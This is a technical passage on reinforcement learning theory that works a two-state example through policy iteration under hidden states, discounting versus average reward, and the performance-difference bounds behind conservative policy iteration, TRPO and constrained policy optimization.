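Suppose the agent in the two-state example cannot tell Low from High. The problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent receives an observation that may fit several states. Here both states give the same observation. The agent has two actions: "keep" stays in either state, and "move" invests in Low and harvests in High. The agent starts in Low, with $\gamma = 0.9$, and its policy is memoryless, meaning it ignores past actions and rewards.

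An agent that always moves alternates between the two states. Its policy is the earlier one that changes the action only in Low, and its value is 14.21 in Low and 15.79 in High. Keeping once has an advantage of $1 + 0.9 \times 14.21 - 14.21 = -0.42$ in Low and $2.5 + 0.9 \times 15.79 - 15.79 = +0.92$ in High.

The agent has to keep in both states or in neither, so the natural score for keeping is its advantage averaged over the states the current policy visits. The current policy, always moving, spends 53% of its discounted time in Low and 47% in High, which gives an average of $+0.21$. The greedy rule therefore switches to always keeping. But an agent that starts in Low and always keeps never reaches High, where keeping has an advantage of 0.92. It loses 0.42 on each of ten discounted visits to Low, and its return falls to 10.

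Investing once and then keeping forever would be worth 22.5, which is 12.5 more than the new policy. Moving would lose 13 in High, but the new policy never visits High, so the greedy rule switches back to moving. The two policies then alternate forever.

| Switch | Advantage in Low | Advantage in High | Average over old visits | Actual gain from Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From always moving to always keeping | −0.42 | +0.92 | +0.21 | −4.21 |
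| From always keeping to always moving | +12.5 | −13 | +12.5 | +4.21 |

Ordinary policy iteration cannot cycle like this, because each round before the last produces a strictly better policy. In *Pathologies of Approximate Policy Iteration in Dynamic Programming*, Bertsekas (2011) treats such oscillations as one of the main ways policy iteration goes wrong when it uses approximations.

These results are consistent with the improvement theorem, because each switch has a negative one-step gain in one of the states and so fails the theorem's condition. Starting from always moving, every memoryless alternative fails it too, because any chance of keeping gives a negative one-step gain in Low. Better memoryless policies exist, but the theorem cannot be used to find them.

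### The shift in hidden states

We can locate the error by splitting the lemma's sum by observation. Let $d^\pi(o)$ be the discounted share of time in which $\pi$ sees observation $o$, and let $d^\pi(s \mid o)$ be the share of those visits on which the state is $s$. The average advantage that the greedy rule uses is $A^\pi(o,a) = \sum_s d^\pi(s \mid o)\,A^\pi(s,a)$. If the old policy sees every observation that the new one does, the lemma becomes

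$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_o d^{\pi'}(o)\sum_a \pi'(a \mid o)\Big[A^\pi(o,a) + \sum_s\big(d^{\pi'}(s \mid o) - d^\pi(s \mid o)\big)A^\pi(s,a)\Big].$$

The second term in the bracket measures how the new policy changes the mix of states behind the observation. Switching from always moving to always keeping raises the share of Low from 53% to 100%. The first term alone would give a gain of 2.15, but the second subtracts 6.36, leaving the actual loss of 4.21.

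Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *The Act of Remembering*, explain in words that the greedy step raises the average action value for the current mix of states and ignores how the mix will change. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, had already described the "dual effect" of a policy change, which alters both the value of each state and the mix of states that produce each observation.

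Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan derived the average-reward version of the lemma in a companion paper, *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (1995), seven years before Kakade and Langford's paper. They write the change in average reward as a sum of the old policy's advantages, weighted by how often the new policy visits each hidden state. They add that the learner cannot use the formula to judge a change in policy, because the formula depends on those visit frequencies.

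### Small steps and random policies

Jaakkola and colleagues solve this problem by changing the policy only slightly. If the agent follows the new policy with a small probability $\alpha$ and the old one otherwise, the mix of hidden states shifts by an amount proportional to $\alpha$. The error is the product of this shift and the change in behaviour, which is also proportional to $\alpha$, so the error is of order $\alpha^2$. The predicted gain is of order $\alpha$ and outweighs the error when $\alpha$ is small enough. They prove this as a policy improvement theorem for partially observable problems.

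In the example, let $p$ be the probability of moving. Starting from Low, the agent makes $5 + 5/(1+18p)$ discounted visits to Low and $5 - 5/(1+18p)$ to High. Its expected reward is $1-p$ in Low and $2.5 + 0.5p$ in High, so

$$J(p) = 17.5 - 2.5p - \frac{7.5(1+p)}{1+18p}.$$

At $p = 1$, the return rises by 2.15 per unit of probability shifted from moving to keeping, which is the horizon factor times the average advantage of 0.21. Keeping 10% of the time raises the return from 14.21 to 14.42. Larger shifts also keep the return above 14.21 until the agent moves less than 9.4% of the time, when the return drops steeply towards 10.

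The slope is zero when $(1+18p)^2 = 51$, which gives $p = 0.34$ and a return of 15.24, the best of any memoryless policy. The agent has to move sometimes to get out of Low, but it should not harvest as soon as it reaches High. Moving about a third of the time keeps it in High for about three steps on average before it harvests. At this policy both actions have an average advantage of zero, so the greedy rule ranks them equally.

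When the agent sees the state, a deterministic policy can always match the best random one. Singh and colleagues show that when states are hidden, the best random policy can be better by an arbitrarily large amount. Their example has two states that look the same and two actions, A and B. In the first state, A gives a reward of $R$ and leads to the second state, while B gives $-R$ and changes nothing. In the second state, the actions swap roles. With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that sees the state can get a return of 10. An agent that always takes the same action gets at most $1 - 9 = -8$, because after one reward of 1 it stays in a state where its action gives $-1$ at every step. An agent that chooses by coin toss at every step gets an expected return of 0.

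The greedy rule also fails here. When the agent always takes A, it spends most of its time in the second state, where B looks better. When it always takes B, it ends up in the first state, where A looks better. The rule therefore switches forever between always taking A and always taking B, and never reaches the coin toss.

Small steps avoid this kind of cycling but may stop at a local maximum, a policy that no small change improves. The two-state example has only one local maximum, because the curve $J(p)$ bends downwards everywhere. In general, finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every problem. Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling credit Michael Littman with this result in *Learning Policies with External Memory* (1999).

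### Shared parameters

A policy that receives the state can still have the same problem. Suppose it has a single adjustable number $p$ and moves with probability $p$ in both states. All the calculations above still apply, even though the agent could in principle treat Low and High differently.

The harm depends on which behaviours the parameter ties together. Suppose $p$ is instead the probability of investing in Low and also of staying in High. The family still has only one parameter, but it now contains the greedy policy, and each policy in it is a mixture of the original policy and the greedy one. The improvement theorem therefore applies, and any increase in $p$ from 0 helps.

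Large problems need some sharing of this kind because they have too many states to store a separate entry for each. Representing policies or values with fewer parameters than states is called function approximation. Slides from a University of Texas at Austin course on Sutton and Barto's textbook warn that with it "we have lost the policy improvement theorem!" The theorem still holds for any policy that meets its condition in every state, but the agent may be unable to represent such a policy.

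### Discounting without a best policy

*Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* argues against discounting in a section titled "Deprecating the Discounted Setting". Sutton, who co-wrote the textbook, later helped make a stronger case in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019). The paper considers continuing tasks, such as routing internet packets, which do not break up into episodes. Among all policies, one always has the highest discounted value in every state, but there is usually no such policy among those that a limited set of parameters can represent.

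The memoryless policies in the two-state example show the difficulty:

| Probability of moving | Return from Low | Return from High | Average reward per step from Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 25 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 13.23 | 21.52 | 1.74 |
| 0.34 | 15.24 | 18.06 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 14.21 | 15.79 | 1.5 |

Moving a third of the time is best from Low, and never moving is best from High. Comparing returns from a fixed start state would determine which policy is better, but Naik and colleagues reject this for continuing tasks because it gives too much weight to the beginning of a task that may go on indefinitely, and the agent may never see its starting state again.

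Another option is to average the discounted values over the states that each policy visits in the long run. The discount factor then has no effect on the ranking. A policy's long-run distribution over states stays the same from one step to the next, so every future reward has the same expected value, and the average discounted value is the horizon factor times the average reward. For example, the policy that always moves spends half its time in each state, so its average discounted value is the mean of 14.21 and 15.79, which is 15, or ten times its average reward of 1.5. Naik and colleagues conclude that the agent should maximise average reward directly. Singh and colleagues had proved the same identity in 1994 and recommended average reward for problems with hidden states.

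Common algorithms do not maximise this average because they choose the action with the highest discounted value in each state. Raising $\gamma$ brings the two objectives closer. For unrestricted policies, the discounted optimum also maximises average reward once $\gamma$ exceeds a critical threshold. Naik and colleagues object that this threshold depends on the unknown environment and that many algorithms become unstable as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For the memoryless policies in the example, no such threshold exists. Starting from Low, the best probability of moving is 0.34 at $\gamma = 0.9$, 0.12 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.04 at $\gamma = 0.999$, and it keeps falling as $\gamma$ rises.

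The argument against discounting is convincing when the task has no meaningful start, but weaker when it has one. Naik and colleagues themselves accept total reward per episode as a natural objective for episodic tasks.

Naik and colleagues' claim that average reward always has a best representable policy also needs a condition. In the example, any $p$ above 0 gives an average reward of $1.75 - 0.25p$, which approaches 1.75 as $p$ shrinks. But at $p = 0$ the agent stays in Low and the average drops to 1, so no policy reaches 1.75. Their assumption that how often a policy visits each state in the long run does not depend on where it starts rules out $p = 0$. Even then, a best policy may not exist unless the agent has to move with some minimum probability.

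The improvement theorem also fails under average reward. In the problem with actions A and B, each deterministic policy has an average reward of $-1$, and the greedy rule still alternates between them, although choosing actions by coin toss would average 0.

Later work has mostly looked for alternatives to plain discounting. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining Average And Discounted Reward Optimality Criteria In Reinforcement Learning*, also favour average reward where a problem has no inherent discounting. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) keeps a discount factor but adjusts the values by the average reward. Its motivation is the conjecture that standard discounting is one reason reinforcement learning has had little success on continuing problems in operations research.

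### Using histories or beliefs as states

The two-state example becomes easy if the agent may use its memory. An agent that knows it starts in Low only has to remember whether it has already acted. It can then move once and keep from then on, which earns the full 22.5.

The general method is to treat the whole history of observations and actions as the state. Situations with the same history then lead to the same predictions about the future, so the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process again and the improvement theorem applies. Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, explains that in the standard model the agent can replace the history with a belief, which is the probability of each hidden state given that history.

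Suppose the agent starts in High with probability 0.3 and gets no further information. If it always keeps, its expected return is $10 + 15q$, where $q$ is the probability of being in High, so the value at the start is 14.5. Moving once swaps the two states, which raises the probability of High to 0.7. Moving once and then keeping has value $3 \times 0.3 + 0.9 \times 20.5 = 19.35$, a one-step gain of 4.85. At a belief of 0.7, moving again would lose 5.35. The greedy policy over beliefs therefore moves once and then keeps. It can do this because the agent's belief changes after the move, even though the two situations look the same.

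With two actions and two observations, there are over a million possible histories after ten steps. Beliefs have a fixed size, but there are infinitely many of them, and updating them requires a model of the environment. An exact method can describe the value of all beliefs with a finite set of linear functions, but Hauskrecht shows how fast that set can grow. With two actions and two observations, a set that starts with one function can grow to 2, 8, 128, 32,768 and then about 2.1 billion functions over five updates. The algorithm can discard many of these, but it is hard to find out which ones.

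In *Policy Gradient in Partially Observable Environments*, Azizzadenesheli, Yue and Anandkumar (2018) cite proofs that no algorithm can solve every infinite-horizon problem over histories. They use policies that depend only on the current observation, and redefine the advantage to depend on three consecutive events rather than one state and action. They report that this extends the guarantees for small policy updates to partially observable problems.

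### Limited memory

A less demanding compromise is to give the agent a small memory that it controls. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a task in which an agent must reach a cookie while an invisible force pulls it down. Pressing a button turns the force off. One bit is enough to record whether the agent has pressed the button, but two standard learning algorithms could not learn to use it reliably. The agent can set the bit without pressing the button, and it then acts as if the force were off. A memory that could store only the agent's actual observations worked better.

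Memory can also cause errors in evaluating a policy. In another of their tasks, the agent must take actions 1, 2 and 3 in that order to earn a reward of 1, and it can remember only its last action. Suppose its policy is already optimal. If the agent takes action 2 first, its memory is the same as it would be after correctly taking actions 1 and 2. An algorithm that estimates an action's value from the estimated value of the next memory state therefore gives this mistake a value of $\gamma$, but gives the correct first action only $\gamma^2$. The algorithm then abandons the optimal policy. Estimating values from complete runs avoids the error, because runs that start with action 2 end without a reward.

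Even exact action values do not guarantee an optimal policy. Toro Icarte and colleagues changed the rewards in this task to favour poor solutions, gave the agent exact action values and let it take small greedy steps. With a memory of one past observation and action, the agent settled on a suboptimal policy, although that memory was large enough for an optimal one. A larger memory solved the problem in this task, but they prove that this does not always work.

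One can also accept an imperfect memory and try to bound the resulting error. Yang and Doan (2026), in *Internal State-Based Policy Gradient Methods for Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, do this for several agents whose individual gains all match changes in one common function. Each agent compresses its history into a finite internal state. For a single agent with rewards between 0 and $r_{\max}$, their version of the lemma adds an error term to the usual sum of advantages:

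$$\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[\mathrm{TV}\big].$$

Here TV is the total variation distance between the belief based on the full history and the belief based on the internal state. It is zero when the internal state preserves all the relevant information. In that case, the learning method approaches an equilibrium at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ updates. Otherwise, the guarantee includes an error that more training cannot remove.

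Using the lemma as an improvement guarantee requires care. Yang and Doan state it as an upper bound on the gain, but their convergence proof uses it as a lower bound, with the error term subtracted. The error term also appears too small for a lower bound if the advantages are averages over the old policy's runs. In the two-state example with no memory, the term cannot exceed $2 \times 3 \times 10 = 60$. But when the agent switches from always keeping to always moving, the gain predicted from those averages is $10 \times 12.5 = 125$, while the actual gain is 4.21.

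Splitting the lemma by observation gives a bound that does cover this case. For each observation, the error is at most the total variation distance between the old and new mixes of hidden states, times the spread of the one-step gains across those states. Here the distance is 0.47 and the spread is 25.5, so with the horizon factor of 10 the bound is 121, which equals the actual error. The spread can grow in proportion to the horizon factor, so in the worst case the error grows with the square of that factor.

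## Predicting a new policy's return from the old policy's data

To predict a new policy's gain in return with the performance difference lemma, an agent needs to know how often that policy visits each state. It cannot observe this until it switches policies, and by then it could measure the new return directly. Most learning algorithms therefore use the old policy's visit frequencies, and several bounds limit the prediction's error.

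### What one policy's data can reveal

Cao starts from three limits on any learner. It can run a system under only one policy at a time, it can compare only two policies at a time, and if it knows nothing about the system's structure, it cannot infer from one policy's behaviour how well another would perform. Without that knowledge, it can only try policies one by one and keep the best. This is impractical even for small problems, since 100 states with two actions each give $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, deterministic policies.

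In a Markov decision process, an action taken in a given state has the same immediate consequences whichever policy chose it, so evidence about the action applies to every policy that uses it. The agent can therefore learn the one-step gains from the old policy's data. That data doesn't let it learn how often the new policy will visit each state, but it knows that the discounted visit counts are never negative and add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

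This is why we can know the sign of a change in return without knowing its exact size. In the two-state example, the greedy policy has one-step gains of 0.8 in Low and 1.3 in High, and the discounted visits add up to 10, so the total gain must be between 8 and 13. The true total gain starting from Low, 12.5, depends on how the visits divide between the two states. If the one-step gain in Low were $-0.8$ instead, the range would be $-8$ to 13, and the sign would also depend on how the visits divide.

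The data must also include trials of actions that the old policy does not take. The current policy in the example collects 1 at every step from Low and never invests, so its data contain no evidence about investing. Kakade and Langford obtain such evidence by having the agent depart from $\pi$ for a single action. The agent follows $\pi$ and departs at each step with probability $1-\gamma$, so the state where it departs is a random draw from the visit distribution. It takes one action at random there and then returns to $\pi$. The discounted rewards from the random action onward estimate that action's value. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) describes a variant for simulators that can return to an earlier state. It tries several actions from the same state and uses the same random numbers in each continuation, so that luck affects all of them alike.

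In principle, old data can also predict the new return without approximation. The agent multiplies the return of each recorded run by the probability of its actions under $\pi'$ divided by their probability under $\pi$. The average is correct if $\pi$ sometimes takes every action that $\pi'$ takes, but each run's weight is a product of one ratio per step, so it can become very large in long runs. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions by coin toss and the new policy is deterministic. After ten steps, only one run in 1,024 agrees with the new policy, and that run has a weight of 1,024, so the estimate depends on a handful of runs. The usual approximation avoids this by reweighting only the current action and ignoring how earlier actions would have changed the state.

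### The policy advantage

The policy advantage is the average advantage of the actions of $\pi'$ over the states that the old policy visits:

$$\mathbb{A} = \sum_s d^\pi(s)\sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\,A^\pi(s,a) = \sum_s d^\pi(s)\,g(s).$$

To see what it predicts, take again the mixture $\pi_\alpha$, which follows $\pi'$ with probability $\alpha$ at each step. Its one-step gain is $\alpha g(s)$, so the lemma gives

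$$J(\pi_\alpha) - J(\pi) = \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi_\alpha}(s)\,g(s).$$

As $\alpha$ goes to 0, the sum approaches $\mathbb{A}$, so the policy advantage times the horizon factor is the slope of the return at $\alpha = 0$. If this slope is positive, a small enough $\alpha$ improves the policy, even if $\pi'$ chooses bad actions in some states.

In the two-state example, starting from Low, the old policy visits only Low, so the policy advantage of the greedy policy is 0.8. Under the mixture, the next state is High with probability $\alpha$ whichever state the agent is in. It therefore makes $9\alpha$ discounted visits to High and $10 - 9\alpha$ to Low, and the gain is

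$$\alpha\big[(10-9\alpha)\times 0.8 + 9\alpha \times 1.3\big] = 8\alpha + 4.5\alpha^2.$$

The policy advantage predicts only the term $8\alpha$, which is 8 of the 12.5 gained by a full switch ($\alpha = 1$). The other 4.5 comes from extra visits to High, where the agent gains more.

The shift in visits can also do harm, as it did when the agent that could not tell Low from High switched to always keeping. In a small worst-case example, an agent stands at the edge of a pit, where it can wait for a reward of 0 or jump in for a reward of 1. In the pit it can rest for a reward of 0 or dig for a reward of $-1$, and it can never get out. The current policy waits at the edge and would rest in the pit, so both states have value 0. The new policy jumps and then digs forever.

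At the edge, jumping has an advantage of 1. The old policy never leaves the edge, so the policy advantage is also 1, and the predicted gain with $\gamma = 0.9$ is 10. But the new policy earns 1 and then loses 1 at every later step, for a total of $1 - 9 = -8$. The data from the edge look even better than the data from Low in the two-state example. An agent that knows only its policy advantage cannot tell which of the two problems it faces.

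### A guarantee for mixtures

Kakade and Langford prove a bound that holds in both problems. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest absolute value of the one-step gain of $\pi'$ in any state, which is 1.3 in the two-state example and 1 in the pit problem. Then for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$J(\pi_\alpha) - J(\pi) \ge \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A} - \frac{2\alpha\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

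The proof treats the mixture as a coin toss at each step that decides which of the two policies chooses the action. With probability $(1-\alpha)^t$, every toss before step $t$ lands on the old policy $\pi$. The state at step $t$ then has the same distribution as under $\pi$ alone, so the average of $g(s_t)$ is the same as in the old data.

Otherwise, the agent has taken at least one action from $\pi'$ and could be anywhere. But $g$ lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ in every state, so its average can be at most $2\varepsilon$ below the old one. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

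$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[g(s_t)] \ge \mathbb{E}_\pi[g(s_t)] - 2\varepsilon\big(1-(1-\alpha)^t\big).$$

The lemma says to multiply by $\alpha\gamma^t$ and add over all steps. The first term adds up to $\alpha\mathbb{A}/(1-\gamma)$. For the second, the two geometric series give

$$\sum_{t=0}^\infty \gamma^t\big(1-(1-\alpha)^t\big) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)} = \frac{\alpha\gamma}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma(1-\alpha))},$$

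and multiplying by $2\alpha\varepsilon$ gives the penalty in the bound. Like the lemma, the bound has the same form in normalised and unnormalised units.

The penalty depends on how $\alpha$ compares with $1-\gamma$. If $\alpha$ is much smaller, the agent will probably take no action from $\pi'$ within the effective horizon, so the states it visits barely change and the penalty is of order $\alpha^2$. If $\alpha$ is much larger, the agent departs from $\pi$ almost at once, and the old data describe almost none of its future.

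In the pit problem, the bound equals the true change in return for every $\alpha$. For a full switch, both are $10 \times (1 - 1.8) = -8$. A general bound that uses only $\mathbb{A}$, $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ therefore cannot guarantee a larger improvement when $\mathbb{A} = \varepsilon$. Kakade and Langford mention that a two-state problem can show this but do not give one. Mixing in the new policy helps as long as $\alpha$ is below one ninth, and the best choice, 0.046, gains 0.19.

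In the two-state example, the same formula gives a very loose lower bound on the improvement. For a full switch the bound is $10 \times (0.8 - 2.34) = -15.4$, although the switch gains 12.5. The bound is positive only for $\alpha$ below 0.049, and its largest value is 0.081.

### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford use the bound to design an algorithm called conservative policy iteration. It relies on a subroutine, the greedy policy chooser, to find a policy whose policy advantage is within $\varepsilon$ of the largest possible. Here $\varepsilon$ is the accuracy of the chooser and no longer the largest one-step gain. As described earlier, training runs begin from a distribution $\mu$ that covers the states well.

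Each round has four steps:

1. The chooser proposes a policy $\pi'$.
2. The agent estimates the policy advantage of $\pi'$ to within $\varepsilon/3$, using single departures from $\pi$.
3. If the estimate is below $2\varepsilon/3$, the algorithm stops and returns $\pi$.
4. Otherwise it mixes in a small share of $\pi'$ and starts again.

An estimate of at least $2\varepsilon/3$ means that the true policy advantage is at least $\varepsilon/3$, so the bound guarantees an improvement. When the algorithm stops, the proposal's true policy advantage is below $\varepsilon$. The chooser's proposal is within $\varepsilon$ of the largest possible policy advantage, so every policy has a policy advantage below $2\varepsilon$.

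The same bound limits the running time. In normalised units, returns lie between 0 and the largest reward $R$, and every update raises the return by at least $\varepsilon^2/(72R)$, so the algorithm calls the chooser at most $72R^2/\varepsilon^2$ times. This holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, where a smaller $\delta$ requires more runs for each estimate. With unnormalised advantages, the limit is $72R^2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$. For $R = 3$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and an accuracy of 0.1, this limit is about 6.5 million calls.

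That is a large number for a problem with two states, but it would be the same for a problem with a billion. Ordinary policy iteration has to examine every state in each round, whereas here the chooser only has to do well on average over the visited states. An estimate of the advantages with an average error of $\varepsilon/2$ is accurate enough.

The steps are tiny because the algorithm must allow for states that it has not seen. The largest one-step gain is a maximum over all states, so data from the old policy cannot determine it. Kakade and Langford instead use the largest value it could take in any problem with rewards between 0 and $R$. With exact estimates, this gives a mixing weight of $(1-\gamma)^2\mathbb{A}/(4R)$ and a guaranteed gain of $(1-\gamma)\mathbb{A}^2/(8R)$ in unnormalised terms. In the two-state example, the policy after the first update would follow the greedy policy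 on one step in 1,500, with a guaranteed gain of 0.0027.

### Bounds for any change of policy

Mixtures are awkward when the policies are neural networks. After a hundred updates, the agent would have to keep the original network and a hundred others, and choose among them at every step. Schulman and colleagues therefore extended the guarantee to any two policies. Let $\alpha$ now be the largest total variation distance between the action probabilities of $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in any state, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. Their bound is

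$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \ge \frac{\mathbb{A}}{1-\gamma} - \frac{4\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2,$$

where $\mathbb{A}$ is the policy advantage of the whole new policy. One of their two proofs relies on the fact that if two distributions are a distance $\alpha$ apart, one can draw from both so that the draws agree with probability $1-\alpha$. Until the first disagreement, the agent is where the old policy would have taken it, and the argument for mixtures applies again.

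The constant is 4 instead of 2 because this bound starts from the advantages of single actions. The absolute differences between the old and new probabilities in a state add up to at most $2\alpha$, so the one-step gain there can be as large as $2\alpha\varepsilon$. The average of this gain can again fall by twice its largest size, which gives the second factor of 2.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, replace the largest distance with an average over the old policy's visits:

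$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \ge \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^\pi(s)\Big[g(s) - \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\,\mathrm{TV}(s)\Big].$$

Here $\mathrm{TV}(s)$ is the total variation distance between the two policies in state $s$, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute one-step gain of the new policy. For a mixture, the new policy is the mixture itself, so with $\alpha = 0.02$ in the two-state example, $\varepsilon$ is $0.02 \times 1.3 = 0.026$ rather than 1.3. The penalty is of order $\alpha^2$ because it multiplies $\varepsilon$ by the distance, and both are proportional to $\alpha$.

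For a mixture with the greedy policy, starting from Low, the three guarantees are as follows:

| Bound | Guaranteed gain at α = 0.02 | Promises a gain for α below | Largest guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kakade and Langford | 0.081 | 0.049 | 0.081 |
| Achiam and colleagues | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.068 |
| Schulman and colleagues | none (−0.027) | 0.017 | 0.034 |

The true gain at $\alpha = 0.02$ is 0.162. The bound for mixtures comes closest because it uses the new policy's mixture form.

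Averaging over visits matters when the new policy differs from the old one mainly in states that the old one rarely visits. Suppose the agent starts in Low and the new policy differs only in High. The old policy never visits High, so the bound of Achiam and colleagues guarantees a gain of at least 0, which is the true gain. The bound of Schulman and colleagues uses the largest distance between the policies in any state, which is 1 here, and guarantees only $-468$.

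Lascu, Šiška and Szpruch (2025), in *PPO in the Fisher–Rao geometry*, combined the averaging with the squared distance. Their penalty has one average over the old policy's visits and another over the states the agent reaches by following $\pi$ for a while, taking one action on which the policies differ, and then following $\pi'$. The old data do not show the second group of states, so to write the penalty in terms of the old visits alone, Lascu and colleagues have to assume that the old policy visits those states often enough. This assumption fails in the pit problem, where the old policy never reaches the pit.

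All these bounds are loose in the two-state example because they cover cases where one departure from $\pi$ changes the agent's states for the rest of its horizon. This happens in the pit, but in the two-state example an agent that invests once and otherwise follows $\pi$ harvests on the next step and returns to Low. At $\alpha = 0.02$ the mixture spends 1.8% of its discounted time in High, while the argument of Achiam and colleagues bounds the shift only by 18%.

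### Uses of a cautious bound

When the one-step gains in all states are known, a simpler bound is often much better. The mixture's return rises by at least the horizon factor times the smallest one-step gain. In the two-state example this bound is $8\alpha$, which guarantees a rise of 0.16 at $\alpha = 0.02$ and 8 for the full switch. A bound with a penalty is useful when some gains are negative or when only their average is known.

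An agent that can update each state separately may not need a penalty bound. Lascu and colleagues study an update that maximises the policy advantage minus a penalty for moving away from the old policy, and prove that it never lowers the return, however weak the penalty. Keeping the old action probabilities in a state makes this objective zero there, so the best choice cannot have a negative one-step gain, and the improvement theorem applies. The argument requires exact advantages and a free choice of action probabilities in each state, and neither is available when a neural network is trained on samples.

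For such networks, the bounds have mostly served as a guide to the form of an algorithm. Schulman and colleagues first describe a method that maximises a version of their lower bound in every round. Keeping the old policy gives a bound of exactly zero, so the maximum is at least zero and the return can never fall. To measure the change, the method uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never smaller than the squared total variation distance. (Pinsker's inequality, which Achiam and colleagues use, would allow half the penalty.)

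Despite the guarantee, the method can fail to improve a poor policy. In the two-state example, the old policy is deterministic, so moving a small probability $\alpha$ to investing creates a divergence of about $\alpha$ rather than $\alpha^2$. The predicted gain is $8\alpha$, but the penalty is at least $468\alpha$, so the method never changes the policy, even though the policy's return from Low is less than half of what the agent could get.

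Schulman and colleagues write that the theoretical penalty would make the steps very small, even for ordinary random policies. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, instead maximises the policy advantage subject to a fixed limit on the divergence. The limit applies to the average divergence over the visited states, because a separate limit for every state would be impractical. They report that the return still tended to rise steadily with these changes, both for simulated robots that swam, hopped and walked and in Atari games played from screen images.

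Achiam and colleagues show how much of the guarantee survives. If the average divergence is at most $\delta$, the return can fall by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and one-step gains of at most 0.1, the bound is 140. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so the bound rules nothing out. The success of trust-region methods is therefore evidence that typical problems are far from the worst case, not a consequence of the bound.

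Achiam and colleagues also apply their bound to costs, such as damage done by a robot, that must stay below a limit during training. Reversing the sign of the penalty gives an upper bound on the new policy's expected cost, which the agent can check before it runs the policy. Caution is more valuable here because rejecting an improvement may do less harm than an accident. Their practical algorithm still drops the penalty to allow larger steps. This leaves only a worst-case bound on how far the cost can exceed its limit, of the same form as the bound on the loss of return.

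### Discount factors close to 1

The penalties in Schulman et al. and Achiam et al. contain the square of the horizon factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, while the predicted gain contains it only once. For any fixed change of policy, the penalty therefore outgrows the predicted gain as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, prove that both guarantees go to minus infinity even when multiplied by $1-\gamma$, which converts a total gain into a gain per step.

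The two-state example with $\alpha = 0.02$ shows how quickly this happens. The per-step guarantee of Achiam and colleagues is 0.007 at $\gamma = 0.9$, $-0.10$ at $\gamma = 0.99$ and $-1.18$ at $\gamma = 0.999$, while the true gain per step approaches 0.0202. The original bound for mixtures does not diverge, because its denominator, $1-\gamma(1-\alpha)$, approaches $\alpha$ rather than zero. Its per-step limit is $\alpha(\mathbb{A} - 2\varepsilon)$, which is never positive because an average of one-step gains cannot exceed the largest of them.

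As described earlier, the performance difference lemma, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, converges to its average-reward version as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The estimate of how far the visits can shift fails in this limit. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) instead says that the lemma itself degenerates.

*Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) expresses the same problem as a limit on the size of an update. It uses its version of the bound to derive a trust region with radius $(1-\gamma)/(8\gamma)$ in total variation distance. The radius is 0.014 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.0013 at $\gamma = 0.99$. At $\gamma = 1$ it is zero, so the region contains only the old policy.

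If the problem ends after $H$ steps, the guarantee for mixtures still holds without discounting. The same proof gives a penalty of at most $\alpha^2\varepsilon H(H-1)$ against a predicted gain of $\alpha H\mathbb{A}$, so this form guarantees an improvement only if $\alpha$ is below $1/(H-1)$, which is about a thousandth when a language model writes a thousand tokens. The bound is still a common starting point for work on training language models. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), which proposes a training method, opens with the result of Schulman and colleagues and the same constant of 4.

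For tasks that never end, Zhang and Ross replace the horizon factor with Kemeny's constant $\kappa$, which measures how quickly the agent moves around its environment. It is the average number of steps the agent takes to reach a target state drawn at random according to the policy's long-run shares of time $\mu^\pi$, or to return to that state if it starts there. This average is the same from every starting state. When $\kappa$ is small, the agent soon reaches any state it normally visits, so the effect of a single unusual action fades quickly.

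Their bound on the average reward per step is

$$\lambda^{\pi'} - \lambda^\pi \ge \sum_s \mu^\pi(s)\,g(s) - 2(\kappa^*-1)\,\varepsilon\sum_s \mu^\pi(s)\,\mathrm{TV}(s),$$

where $g$ now uses average-reward advantages, $\varepsilon$ bounds their size under the new policy, and $\kappa^*$ is the largest Kemeny constant of any policy. The proof has two parts. The error from using the old long-run shares is at most $2\varepsilon$ times the total variation distance between the old and new shares. That distance is in turn at most $\kappa^*-1$ times the average distance between the policies.

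The theorem requires an ergodic problem. The two-state example is not ergodic, so $\kappa^*$ has no finite value there. If every action had a one-in-ten chance of leading to the wrong state, the example would be ergodic, and the slowest policy, which chooses to stay in each state, would have a constant of 6.

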